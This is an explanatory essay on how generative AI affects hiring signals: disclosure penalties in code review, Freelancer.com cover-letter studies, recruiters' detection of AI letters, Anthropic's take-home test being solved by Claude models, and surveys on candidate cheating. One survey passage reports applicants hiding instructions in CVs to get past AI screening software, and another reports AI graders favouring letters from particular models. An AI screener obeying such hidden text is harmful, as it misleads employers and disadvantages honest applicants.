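Suppose an author has used AI and has to decide whether to mention it. Admitting it costs a certain amount of standing, *D*, which is the disclosure penalty. Saying nothing costs nothing unless someone finds out. If that happens with probability *p* and costs *E*, the expected cost of silence is *p* × *E*. Someone who cares only about standing stays silent when

*p* × *E* < *D*, or equivalently *p* < *D*/*E*.

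Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty is larger when a third party reveals the AI use than when the author discloses it. Ober does not report how much larger, so the table below assumes a penalty of one standard deviation for exposure. The other penalties come from the two experiments on code review.

| Reviewers and author | Disclosure penalty (*d*) | Silence pays if the chance of exposure is below |
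|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, reviewers who do not use AI | 0.46 | 46% |
| Chinese company, author is a woman | 0.42 | 42% |
| Chinese company, author is a man | 0.21 | 21% |
| Microsoft | 0.07 | 7% |
| Chinese company, reviewers who use AI | 0.02 | 2% |

The penalties in the bottom two rows could be zero, in which case any risk of exposure would make admitting AI use the better choice. At the Chinese company, the penalty for admitting it is twice as large for women as for men, so women have more reason to hide it.

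Exposure seems unlikely for any single piece of work. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes research in which people who had not been told about AI generally treated a message as fully human-written. In Atlassian's figures, disclosing AI use lowers the share of people who would recommend a colleague by 24 points. If about 70% would recommend a colleague who stays silent, then even if being caught ended every chance of a recommendation, silence would give an author better odds whenever the risk of exposure was below 24/70, or about 34%.

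Hiding AI use is much riskier among people who work together for years than for a job applicant who will meet the recruiter once. Suppose a programmer submits 50 changes a year and each has a 2% chance of revealing hidden AI use. The chance of at least one exposure within the year is 64%, above every threshold in the table.

Most of the workers Atlassian surveyed said they were open about their AI use, which the formula alone would not predict. Some may work where the penalty for admitting it is small, some may dislike deceiving colleagues, and some may have overstated how open they are.

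A disclosure requirement, which some open-source projects have adopted, therefore weighs most on people who would feel bad about breaking it. Suppose a team has ten authors who used AI and ten who did not, and four of the AI users obey the rule while six say nothing, with a 5% chance of exposure. Using Atlassian's figures, each of the four loses 24 points, while each of the six has an expected loss of at most 3.5.

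Six of the sixteen authors who declared nothing did use AI, and this hurts the ten who didn't, like the applicants who wrote their own letters. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave up some of their own money to punish others for using language models. They punished people who reported low use more harshly than people whose low use they could see for themselves, so authors who honestly report minor use may get little credit for it.

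Gai concludes that employers should not force people to disclose AI use. She expects women and other groups whose competence colleagues already question to avoid AI or lie about using it. Laura McDonough of Canada's Future Skills Centre told HR Reporter that people should keep disclosing for now, while guidance on AI use is lacking. Without disclosure, a reviewer cannot tell how much of the author's skill the code reflects, but if disclosure is compulsory, mainly honest authors will comply.

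Making disclosure the default may work better than demanding honesty. Some coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, now add a line to each change naming the AI as co-author. A programmer who wants to hide AI use has to delete that line rather than just not mention the AI. It is unknown whether reviewers penalise these automatic lines, because Butler and colleagues tested a plain sentence, before such labels became standard.

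### Reviewers who use AI themselves

Code reviews also show managers and fellow programmers how skilled the reviewer is, for example when a reviewer spots a subtle security hole. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, 81.2% of the engineers said they used AI when reviewing code, and 34% said they did so often or always.

Using AI can make strong and weak reviewers harder to tell apart. Suppose a change contains four bugs, and a strong reviewer finds three of them unaided while a weak one finds one. An AI tool also finds three, and each reviewer reports every bug that they or the tool caught. If the tool's misses are unrelated to the reviewer's, the strong reviewer now reports 3.75 bugs on average and the weak one 3.25. The gap has shrunk from two bugs to half a bug, though the team is better protected because both reviewers report more bugs.

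Strong and weak reviewers still differ in how they handle the AI tool's mistakes. The tool also flags problems that do not exist, and a weak reviewer is more likely to pass these on. The false alarms in a review, and how the reviewer explains a problem when the author disagrees, are better evidence of the reviewer's skill than the number of bugs found.

Reviewers rarely have to hide this use. The Microsoft engineers rated their comfort with others knowing at 5.97 out of 7, but rated their eagerness for others to know lower. Many may therefore never mention it, in which case the author receiving their comments will not know.

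A reviewer who relies heavily on a model may also pass on any bias the model has about the author. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested how language models rated scientific papers that carried different statements about AI. No model gave significantly lower ratings to papers that disclosed AI help with writing, code or research, but every model gave lower ratings to papers that named an AI as the author, by 0.22 to 4.12 points.

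## Cover letters on a freelance job site

Unlike a code reviewer, who often knows the author and can run the program, an employer on a freelance site chooses among strangers, and a short cover letter is one of the few things that tells them apart. Much of the best evidence on how AI changed these letters comes from Freelancer.com, where people and companies hire workers for small online jobs. The site records how long workers spend on each application, whom the employer hires and how the employer rates the result. In April 2023 it gave some members a tool that wrote a cover letter with one click. The site logged every use of the tool, so researchers, unlike employers, can see which applicants used it.

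Two teams of economists have used these records. *Making Talk Cheap*, by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, covers coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. Cui and colleagues studied web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Both found that employers came to rely much less on tailored letters. It is less clear how much harm this did, and to whom.

### How employers hire on the site

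An employer posts a job, such as fixing a web page, with a price range. Workers apply with a cover letter and a bid, the price they want. The site ranks the applications mainly by a reputation score based on each worker's past jobs and reviews. The employer reads down the list, may chat privately with some applicants, and hires one or none. When the job ends, the two sides rate each other out of five stars.

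Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 jobs priced between $30 and $250, which drew 2.7 million applications. A job attracted 29 applications on average before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 63 afterwards. The researchers estimated from clicks and rankings that an employer considered only about 12 applications per job before the release and 17 after it.

### Measuring tailoring and effort

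Galdin and Silbert scored how closely each cover letter addressed the job. They had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compare each letter with the job post and answer nine questions with a 0, 1 or 2. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood how hard the task was. The other four concerned general quality, such as clear English and evidence of relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 18. Workers who sent nearly the same text to several employers got no marks for tailoring.

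On this scale, a perfect letter with no tailoring to the job would score about 5. The average letter before ChatGPT scored 5.2, so most workers were probably not tailoring much.

Using one AI to grade letters that another AI may have written invites suspicion. On a small sample, though, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. Cui and colleagues also measured tailoring without a language model, by counting the keywords a letter shared with the job post and giving rare words more weight, and found a similar decline in the value of tailoring.

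Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker opening the job post and sending the application. The measure is rough, since a worker may be interrupted after opening a post. Before ChatGPT, the average time was 1.5 minutes, and more than three quarters of applications with a usable time took under two minutes. About 40% of applications from that period had no usable time, possibly because some workers collected job posts with software and never opened the page.

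### What a tailored letter was worth before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, a cover letter one standard deviation more tailored, or about three points on the scale, improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. When the researchers separated tailoring from general polish in the score, they found that employers valued the tailoring, but the value of the polish was indistinguishable from zero.

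Employers had good reason to value tailored cover letters. A worker's letter was usually more tailored when that worker spent longer on the application. Among 8,185 workers who got the job, those whose letters were one standard deviation better were about five percentage points more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Controlling for time spent shrank that difference by about two fifths, and also correcting for differences in writing speed made it undetectable. The letter therefore seems to have been useful mainly as a sign of effort, which employers could not see directly.

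These completion figures cover only people whom employers chose. A worker who won a job despite a poor letter probably had some other strength, so the link between letters and good work may have been stronger among all applicants.

### What changed after ChatGPT

Letters written with the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, more than twice the earlier average. To see how employers responded once the market had time to settle, Galdin and Silbert compared jobs posted before ChatGPT's release with jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

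| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score, from 0 to 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in the bid worth as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Cut in the bid worth as much as a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Higher chance of a five-star result with a letter one standard deviation better | About 5 points | None detectable |

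Employers' interest in tailoring began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared and fell further when the site launched its tool. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored three points higher raised the chance of winning a job by 30 to 40%. After the tool's launch, the gain was about 10%.

The letters' scores became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 to 4.6, which contradicts the common explanation that AI made all letters look alike. Employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Workers who spent more time on their application still did better work after hiring, by nearly as much as before, but employers could no longer see that effort in the letter.

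The site's tool accounts for only part of the AI use. It produced 14% of applications after ChatGPT's release, but workers could also paste a job post into an outside chatbot, and the site's data would not show this. Among letters written without the site's tool, those that took one minute scored about 5.5 before ChatGPT and about 7.7 in 2024. Outside chatbots are the most likely reason, although the workers themselves may also have changed.

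### Galdin and Silbert's model of the market

These comparisons do not show whether employers ended up with less able workers. AI may also have changed which jobs people posted and how fast freelancers worked. To isolate the effect of letters becoming less informative, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT, based on Spence's account of signals.

1. Each worker has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest payment they would accept for the job. Employers can see neither.
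2. The worker chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the letter. Effort costs able workers less, and they bear that cost whether or not they win the job.
3. More effort produces a better letter on average, but luck also plays a part.
4. The employer sees the bid, the letter and a few facts such as the worker's reputation and country, and uses the letter and these facts to estimate ability. The employer then hires whoever seems the best value, or nobody.
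5. Everyone's expectations are right on average. Employers know how well letters predict ability, and workers know how a different bid or a longer letter would change their chances.

The researchers could observe bids, time and hiring decisions, but not ability or cost, so they inferred those from what they observed. For example, a worker might bid $100 with a 2% chance of winning, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.04 percentage points. Bidding a dollar more would gain the worker 2 cents on average, but would also lose, on average, 0.04% of the profit from winning the job. At the most profitable bid these two amounts are equal, so the profit must be $50 and the job must cost this worker $50.

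The same reasoning applies to effort. If another minute on the letter would raise the chance of winning by half a percentage point, that minute is worth 25 cents to a worker who would make a $50 profit on the job. A worker who stops there must need about 25 cents to make up for the effort of another minute. Someone who keeps writing for five minutes at the same return must find writing easier than someone who stops after one, and Galdin and Silbert count the person who writes longer as more able.

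This is the model's most debatable step, because a capable worker who was in a hurry or had ten other applications to send would look less able than they were. The link between effort and five-star results supports the approach, but only for workers who were hired.

The estimate that more than a quarter of workers have a negative cost, meaning they would pay to do the job, is also clearly wrong. The likely reason is that the model covers one job at a time, but a newcomer may accept a loss on a first job to earn a review that brings in later ones.

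With these caveats, the estimates suggest that employers would pay about $52 more for a worker one standard deviation more able. The correlation between letter quality and ability was 0.55. More able workers tended to have slightly higher costs (a correlation of 0.19), perhaps because they had better uses for their time.

### The simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert then removed letters from the model and left the rest unchanged. In this simulated market, workers compete only on price, and employers judge ability from the few facts they can see.

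Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average winning bids fell by 5%, from $108 to $103. Able workers lose out because employers cannot recognise them and because their higher costs make it hard to match the lowest bids. The most able workers with the highest costs had the largest drop, winning 24% fewer jobs.

Total surplus, roughly the value of the work to employers minus what it costs workers to provide it, fell by only 1%. The part that went to workers fell by 4%, even though they no longer had to write letters. The part that went to employers rose by less than 1%, because they paid less for less able workers. Most of the harm therefore fell on the able workers whom employers passed over.

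These figures come from a simulation on data from before ChatGPT. Nobody has observed employers hiring top workers 19% less often. The simulation treats letters as worthless, but in 2024 employers still valued a better letter more than half as much as they had before. It also leaves out new ways employers might judge applicants, such as paid trials, and any productivity gains from AI.

The market's actual prices do little to test the simulation. The average winning bid fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 afterwards, close to the simulated fall of 5%. But the average of all bids fell by almost the same proportion, so the drop in winning bids may have had nothing to do with letters becoming less informative. The lowest bidder won 24% of awarded jobs before ChatGPT and 16% after. That seems to contradict the idea that employers now choose on price, though with twice as many applicants, any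 one bidder is less likely to win.

### How the letter tool affected workers and employers

Cui and colleagues could study the tool's effect more directly because only members paying at least $8.95 a month had it. They compared outcomes for workers with and without access, before and after the launch. If both groups' outcomes would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any change in the gap between them is the tool's effect.

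Access clearly led to more tailored letters. It also seemed to bring more callbacks, meaning private chats that employers opened with applicants. These rose by 5.2%, from about 7.4 to 7.8 per 100 applications. The researchers call this result only suggestive. Workers with access were already far more active on the site and had better reputations, and the gain becomes uncertain if the two groups were already diverging even slightly before the launch.

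The tool could help the workers who have it without helping workers overall. If one of ten applicants gets a better letter, that person's chance of a chat improves, but if all ten do and the employer still chats with only one, the average chance remains one in ten.

Meanwhile, employers paid less attention to tailoring. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, starting in the first month, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before the launch, and so knew what earlier letters looked like, reduced their reliance on tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for those who had not.

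Workers who did not use the tool also lost out. For their letters, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36%, compared with 70% for letters the tool had written. The difference suggests that employers recognised some AI letters but could not reliably tell them from the rest, so they trusted everyone's letters less. Part of the 36% drop may also come from workers who used ChatGPT instead of the site's tool.

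Most people who used the tool barely edited its text, and more than three quarters of AI letters were sent within a minute of being generated. When workers spent about three minutes longer than usual on a letter, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given that only 0.44% of AI-assisted applications led to an offer. The extra time may have improved the letter, or workers may have spent longer on applications for jobs that already suited them.

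### Whether work histories can replace letters

As letters lost value, employers turned to workers' records. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks grew 22% stronger, though the link between reputation and final offers did not change. Galdin and Silbert found that the value employers placed on a better reputation rose from $28 to $46.

A worker's record may not contain the information that cover letters used to provide. In Galdin and Silbert's model, a worker's reputation, country and speed in responding to the job post together explain about 3% of the variation in ability. Letters had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, so they explained about 30%. An employer who relies on reputations instead of letters therefore seems to lose most of what they knew about workers' ability.

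That comparison understates how useful reputations are, because it covers only the kind of ability that makes writing applications easier. A reputation can also reflect punctuality or good communication, whose value is a separate part of the model. With bid and estimated ability held equal, employers valued workers with high reputations about $87 more than workers with no previous jobs on the site.

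Reputation was also more closely linked to actual results than cover letters were. Among workers hired before ChatGPT, those with a reputation one standard deviation better were about eight percentage points more likely to get a five-star result, compared with about five points for a letter one standard deviation better. A good record is therefore at least as useful a guide to finished work as a good letter was, but an employer cannot tell from it who has thought about this particular job.

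The switch is hardest on newcomers, who have no record. Before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers who applied had never won a job on the site, although they sent only 13% of the applications. A careful letter was one of the few ways they could compete. Galdin suggested to the Tuck School of Business that employers could hire someone for the first tenth of a job before committing to the rest. This would give newcomers a chance to prove themselves, but it would take more of the employer's time than reading a letter.

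Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the market as a whole in the five months after the launch. The share of jobs that led to a hire and the share that workers completed stayed the same, and bids and pay were stable. The steady hiring rate fits the simulation, in which it falls by only 1.5%, but the steady pay does not fit the simulated 5% drop. These totals also don't show whether able workers lost out, because a job counts the same whether a weaker or a stronger worker finished it.

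### Graduate jobs and the recruiters who read the letters

In the Dutch experiment by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, ChatGPT improved students' cover letters but did not win them more interviews. The letters were for entry-level salaried jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo. Students had about an hour to write them, and they averaged 430 words, nearly five times the length of a typical letter on Freelancer.com.

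ChatGPT cut grammar and spelling errors in these letters by nearly 40%, but it also used longer words, which made the text harder to read. That would explain why recruiters saw no gain in clarity. The passages about motivation did not clearly improve either, even though the students asked for help with the content of those passages in 73% of their conversations with ChatGPT. But with only 137 students, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect on interviews.

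In their second experiment, the researchers asked 401 recruiters, mostly from the UK, to grade five of these letters each. They told one group nothing about AI, told a second that some applicants had used ChatGPT and asked which ones, and told a third which letters ChatGPT had helped with.

Recruiters who had to guess whether a letter was AI-assisted were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Those who knew which letters were AI-assisted did not mark them down. However, they graded strong letters that students had written alone about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than did recruiters who knew only that some applicants had used ChatGPT. The odds that they rated the writers of these letters likely to get an interview were also about 2.3 times as high. For weak letters, knowing made no detectable difference.

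Much of the gap seems to come from suspicion. Compared with recruiters who had heard nothing about AI, those who knew only that some letters were AI-assisted gave strong unaided letters slightly lower grades, and those who knew which letters were assisted gave them slightly higher grades. Neither difference is reliable by itself. The strong group also contained only four letters, two with AI help and two without, so the quirks of a single letter could matter a lot.

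The result differs from the disclosure penalty in code review, where people rated an author lower for admitting AI use. The applicants who used AI kept their grades but still fell behind strong competitors who had not used it. Those competitors benefit only if the recruiter can be sure they wrote alone. A statement in the letter would not be enough, because an applicant who used ChatGPT could write the same thing.

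Abbas Nejad and colleagues also estimated the economic loss with a model in which the best applicants go to the best employers. When AI improves weak applicants' letters more than strong applicants', some people end up in the wrong jobs, and the value of the matches falls by up to 0.8%. This is close to the 1% loss in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, although the two models measure different things.

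### When writing help does no harm

The strongest evidence that writing help can be harmless comes from a 2021 experiment by Wiles (formerly van Inwegen), Munyikwa and Horton. Jobseekers with software that corrected their writing were hired 8% more often, and those hired earned 10% more per hour. Yet employers bought at least as many hours of work from them and were just as likely to hire them again. The marketplace where the experiment ran helped to fund it.

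There are several reasons why that result and the Freelancer.com findings can both be true.

The software in 2021 only corrected sentences jobseekers had written themselves, while the tool on Freelancer.com wrote the whole letter, including the part tailored to the job. Galdin and Silbert found that employers on the site valued tailoring, not general polish.

The jobseekers in 2021 were also writing for a different purpose, since they would use the same profile of about 70 words for every application. The profile never showed interest in a particular job, so help with writing it could not hide a lack of interest.

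Employers in 2021 also had little reason to doubt what they read. Generative AI was not yet widespread, and only some applicants had the correcting software. By 2023, employers knew that anyone could produce a polished letter, and they discounted even the ones workers had written themselves.

Writing help is therefore likely to leave hiring decisions as good as before if it makes an applicant's own facts easier to read and employers have other evidence of skill. Hiring decisions are likely to get worse if the help imitates the effort employers relied on to judge applicants, and applicants have little else to show. This is an inference from differences between the studies, since no experiment compared these conditions directly.

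### Salaried jobs

The loss of trust in letters probably extends to salaried jobs, because employers there also use letters to choose whom to interview. Kessler, the Wharton economist, has seen this loss of trust when hiring research assistants. In *AI killed the cover letter* (Gioino, 2026), he says the best letters he has received in 15 years all arrived in the past 12 months, and all of them mentioned his research. He now looks more at whether students take his course or come to his office hours. He expects cover letters to disappear because employers will either ignore them or stop asking for them.

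The 19% and 14% figures should not be applied to salaried jobs, because they depend on workers competing on price for jobs worth a few hundred dollars at most. Many salaried jobs have a fixed pay range, so an employer who hires a weaker candidate may not save any money, and the small gain for employers in the simulation could become a loss. But salaried employers usually interview candidates, which gives them a chance to correct a mistaken impression from a letter.

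Graduates applying for a first job resemble newcomers on Freelancer.com because they have little work history. Experienced workers on the site had reviews to fall back on, so Cui and colleagues expect the loss of cover letters as a signal to do more damage where such records are missing. Freelancer.com also limits how many applications each worker can send in a month. AI could increase applications much more elsewhere, and they note that in 2025 LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in applications over a year.

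Employers who receive many letters may be tempted to have AI read them, which can bias their choices. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade the students' letters, it consistently gave higher scores to those it had helped to write, although it was not told which they were. The human recruiters showed no consistent preference. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar bias towards particular models, regardless of the candidate's quality. An employer who screens with AI may therefore invite one of two equally qualified applicants and reject the other because they used different chatbots.

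## Take-home tests and remote interviews

Employers who stop trusting cover letters have to rely more on the later stages of hiring, usually a test and then an interview. Many applicants now do both at home, where the employer cannot see what else is on their screen. Tests used to be harder to fake than letters, since good writing could not make up for a slow program. That advantage has shrunk because language models can now solve many of the tests.

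### Anthropic's test for engineers

This happened to one of the tests used at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Tristan Hume describes it in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, from early 2026. Hume is a lead on the team that makes Anthropic's programs run faster on specialised AI chips, and designed the test to find more engineers for that team.

In late 2023 Anthropic did not have enough people to program the chips it was about to receive. An appeal on Twitter brought in more promising candidates than the team could interview, so Hume spent two weeks writing a take-home test, which candidates complete on their own computers. They get a program for a simulated chip and have to make it run in as few processor clock cycles as possible. The starting program does one thing at a time, but the chip can do many at once, so there are more possible improvements than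 anyone could make in the four hours allowed.

About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. A 50-minute interview with each of them would have taken more than 800 hours of engineers' time. The test also helped candidates with little on their CVs, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree.

Anthropic normally asks candidates to do take-home tests without AI, but it allowed AI on this one because engineers use it in the job. The test still failed, even though candidates had no AI use to hide. By May 2025, Hume estimated that more than half of them would have done better to hand the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An unreleased version of Claude Opus 4 then wrote a faster program than almost any human had written in four hours.

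Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version of the test there. He also cut the time limit from four hours to two, because finding four free hours had been delaying candidates by weeks. The new version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. The model then stopped improving its program at an apparent limit on the chip's memory, where most people also stop. When Hume told it how low the cycle count could go, it found the trick that gets round the limit. After two hours it had matched the best result any candidate had achieved in that time, and that candidate had relied heavily on Claude 4.

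That result was about 1,790 cycles. With software that let Opus 4.5 spend more computing power on the problem, it reached 1,579 cycles in two hours and eventually 1,363. When Hume wrote, people with unlimited time could still do much better, but Anthropic has released stronger models since.

### How a test stops separating people

An invented example shows why the second failure was worse than the first. Five candidates take a test marked out of 100, and each hands in the better of their own answer and the model's.

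| Candidate | Score without AI | Score with a model that gets 70 | Score with a model that gets 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 95 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 95 |
| D | 45 | 70 | 95 |
| E | 30 | 70 | 95 |

When the model scores 70, the employer can no longer tell C, D and E apart but can still pick out A and B. Anthropic was in roughly this position after Opus 4, when its test still identified the strongest candidates. When the model scores 95, everyone hands in the same answer, and an employer with one job to fill has a one in five chance of choosing A.

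The test would work again if A could improve the model's answer from 95 to 98 and the others could not. Some of Hume's colleagues suggested setting the pass mark well above what Claude Code achieves alone. But people spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, while the model starts improving the program almost at once. Hume feared that the best strategy would be to let the model work and watch it.

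Other colleagues wanted to ban AI, but Hume did not, partly because Anthropic would struggle to enforce a ban and partly because engineers still contribute a great deal when working with AI. An unenforced ban can also reverse the ranking. If A obeys it and the other four quietly submit the model's answer, A's 90 is the lowest score of the five.

### How many candidates cheat

The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a UK body for organisations that recruit graduates and apprentices, surveys employers every year. In 2026, 92% had suspected or confirmed misconduct by candidates during selection, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024 (ISE, 2026). The most common forms were unauthorised AI use in interviews and online tests.

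The 92% figure combines suspicions with confirmed cases and covers every kind of misconduct, so it does not mean that 92% of employers caught someone using AI. It also counts employers rather than candidates, and a few cheats are enough for a large employer to be included. If one candidate in 100 cheated, an employer that tested 250 people would have a 92% chance of testing at least one cheat. The trend is more informative than the level. The share of employers reporting occasional misconduct rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, although employers may also have become more watchful.

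Candidates' own answers give a better idea of how many use AI. Prospects Luminate reports that one in ten students in a 2025 survey by the UK careers service Prospects had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews. Others may have used it without admitting it, and some who admitted it may have had permission.

Even if only one in ten candidates cheats, cheats can make up a much larger share of those who pass. Suppose 100 candidates take an online test, and ten of them cheat with AI and pass. If a fifth of the other 90 pass unaided, that adds 18, so more than a third of the 28 people who pass cheated.

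In a 2025 survey by Greenhouse, a US company that sells recruitment software, 65% of US hiring managers said they had caught applicants using AI deceptively, according to Fortune (2025). The methods included reading from AI-written scripts, hiding instructions in a CV to get past screening software, and appearing on video as a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a person. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* gives separate figures of 32% for AI scripts, 32% for fake voices or backgrounds and 18% for deepfakes.

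Only the scripts bear directly on whether a candidate knows the answers. Changing one's appearance can be trivial by comparison. In Greenhouse's survey of job seekers, 36% of those in the US said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in a video interview, and 59% of that group wanted to look more professional.

Much of the deception that employers see does not require AI. In *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, Kitson (2026) reports that 87% of UK and Irish employers in Greenhouse's 2026 survey had seen applicants try new ways of getting past screening. These included claiming skills they lacked, which 55% had seen, and hiding text for AI screeners, which 25% had seen.

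### Real applicants taken for fakes

Suspicion also harms people who have done nothing wrong. The 2026 survey covered 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the US, the UK, Ireland, Germany and Australia. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 90% of them "believe they've turned away real candidates because of suspected fake or AI-generated applications". About a third (34%) said they often screened out legitimate candidates for this reason.

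The 90% figure reflects what recruiters believe. They seldom find out who was behind an application they rejected, so they are guessing about their own mistakes. In the headline of Cawley's (2026) *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, recruiters "admit" turning real candidates away, which makes the guess sound like an established fact.

The phrase "fake or AI-generated" also covers two different cases. A fake application comes from someone who does not exist or is not who they claim to be, while an AI-generated one can come from a real person who had ChatGPT write their letter. A recruiter who rejects that person has turned away a real candidate but was right about the AI, so the survey cannot show how often recruiters reject people who wrote every word themselves. That must happen fairly often if many recruiters do no better than those in the Dutch cover-letter experiment,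 who were right about AI use 49% of the time.

Large numbers of applications make hasty rejections more likely. The news site The Markup (2026) advertised a job and received more than 400 applications within 12 hours, and the employee who read them all saw signs that many were not genuine. UK graduate jobs attract an average of 141 applications each, according to the ISE.

### Telling candidates the rules

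The easiest response is for employers to tell candidates how they may use AI. In the ISE's 2026 survey, 82% of employers gave guidance on acceptable AI use, up from 55% a year earlier. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, also recommends that employers give this guidance and warn candidates about the legal consequences of fraud.

Guidance helps candidates who do not know whether they may use a chatbot to practise or to correct their grammar. It does little to stop those who intend to cheat. As with candidate A and the ban, a rule without supervision can leave an honest applicant worse off than one who ignores it.

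### Tests and interviews in person

Watching candidates work is the most direct way to see what they can do alone. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 39% of US hiring managers said they were holding more in-person interviews to check that candidates were genuine. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person round to make sure candidates knew the fundamentals.

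Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) describes software that supplies answers during a live video interview. Some recruiters try to spot candidates who use it, and others ask people to come to the office.

Meeting in person requires travel, rooms and staff time. It is hardest on people who live far away, care for someone, have a disability that makes travel difficult or cannot take a day off from their current job. An employer with 141 applicants will not invite them all, so an unsupervised online stage usually comes first. In the example of 28 people who passed an online test, an employer that invited 12 at random would give about four places to people who had cheated. It might catch all four in person, but it would never meet the honest candidates they displaced.

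Professional bodies face a harder choice than employers. An employer can correct a bad hire, but a professional qualification certifies its holder's competence to every future client. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accountancy body based in London, announced in December 2025 that it would stop offering remote exams from March 2026 except in special circumstances. It had introduced them during the pandemic, and its leaders had concluded that cheating methods were developing faster than the safeguards.

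Exam companies disagree about whether remote exams need to end. Dalrymple (2026), in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure, fair*, argues that several layers of security can protect remote exams while giving candidates more choice and better access. Dalrymple works for PSI, which sells exam services and gains if others agree. The point about access is still sound, because candidates who live a day's travel from the nearest test centre lose a good deal when remote exams end.

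Monitoring people at home can drive applicants away. In another survey, 26% of job seekers named AI monitoring as a reason to walk away from an application (Greenhouse, *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*).

In-person invigilation no longer guarantees unaided work either, because smart glasses can give the wearer access to AI during an exam. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) called a case in New Zealand the tip of the iceberg and warned that banning the glasses would not solve the problem. Invigilators can ask candidates to take glasses off, but many people need theirs to read the exam paper.

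### Letting candidates use AI

An employer that lets everyone use AI no longer has to detect it and can judge how well people work with it. Canva, an Australian design software company, announced in June 2025 that it expected many of its engineering candidates to use AI in technical interviews. The company had found that AI could answer its older questions too easily, so it wrote more open-ended ones.

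Fears of AI cheating are exaggerated, according to a report by Clevry, a company that sells hiring assessments. Clevry surveyed 382 HR professionals in the UK and the US. HRreview's *Fears of AI cheating in hiring ‘overblown’* relays Clevry's argument that the risk depends mainly on how employers design their tests. In the same article, Claudia Nuttgens of the recruitment firm AMS says her firm is exploring assessments that allow ChatGPT, since many people will use such tools at work.

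The candidate's contribution is hard to see. If the employer receives only the finished program, someone who caught three of the model's mistakes looks the same as someone who got a clean answer by luck. An interviewer who watches the candidate work can see the difference, for example when the candidate tests a suggestion before accepting it. But this takes about an hour per person, and the interviewer has to know the tools well enough to judge.

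Allowing AI openly also favours people who already have experience with it, including those who could afford a better subscription to practise with. Giving all candidates the same tool during the test removes only part of that advantage. An employer that wants to assess unaided skill will still need a supervised test.

### Harder and stranger tasks

After the second version failed, Hume tried making the test harder. The first attempt was based on one of the trickier problems Hume had solved at Anthropic, rearranging data on a chip without causing delays. Opus 4.5 found a good shortcut that Hume had not thought of. Hume changed the problem to block the shortcut, and the model seemed stuck, but it solved that version too when given more time to reason. Hume thinks the model had plenty of examples in its training data because engineers on many kinds of chip have struggled with this problem.

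For the second attempt, Hume chose something few people have written about. The new test's puzzles resemble programming games in which the player has only a tiny, awkward set of instructions and must solve each puzzle with as few of them as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume wrote, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still beat the model. Candidates get no debugging tools and must decide whether to build some, with AI if they like. Hume wants to see how they make that decision, among other things.

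Unlike the first test, the puzzles do not resemble the job. Hume accepts this with regret because "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Strange tasks may also favour people who enjoy puzzle games over equally good engineers who don't.

An employer also has to keep replacing the test. Hume's first version lasted well over a year, but the second lasted only several months. Anthropic could try the test on its own models before releasing those models, and Hume had Claude build a new simulated machine in under a day. A small company that buys a standard test and reuses it for years has neither advantage.

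### Follow-up questions

A shorter remedy is to ask candidates about the work they handed in. The interviewer might ask why they chose one method over another, or how the program would have to change to meet a changed requirement. Candidates who understand their answer can usually adapt it, without having to start over like someone who pasted it in.

Interviewing each of the 28 people who passed in the earlier example for half an hour would take 14 hours, far less than interviewing all 100 applicants. But follow-up questions are harder on people who are nervous or speak in a second language, and they are less useful over video, where a candidate can pass them to a model. In 2023, Hume wrote a live interview question to test problem-solving more than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved its first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved its second. Anthropic still uses the question because AI can solve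 the company's other live questions too.

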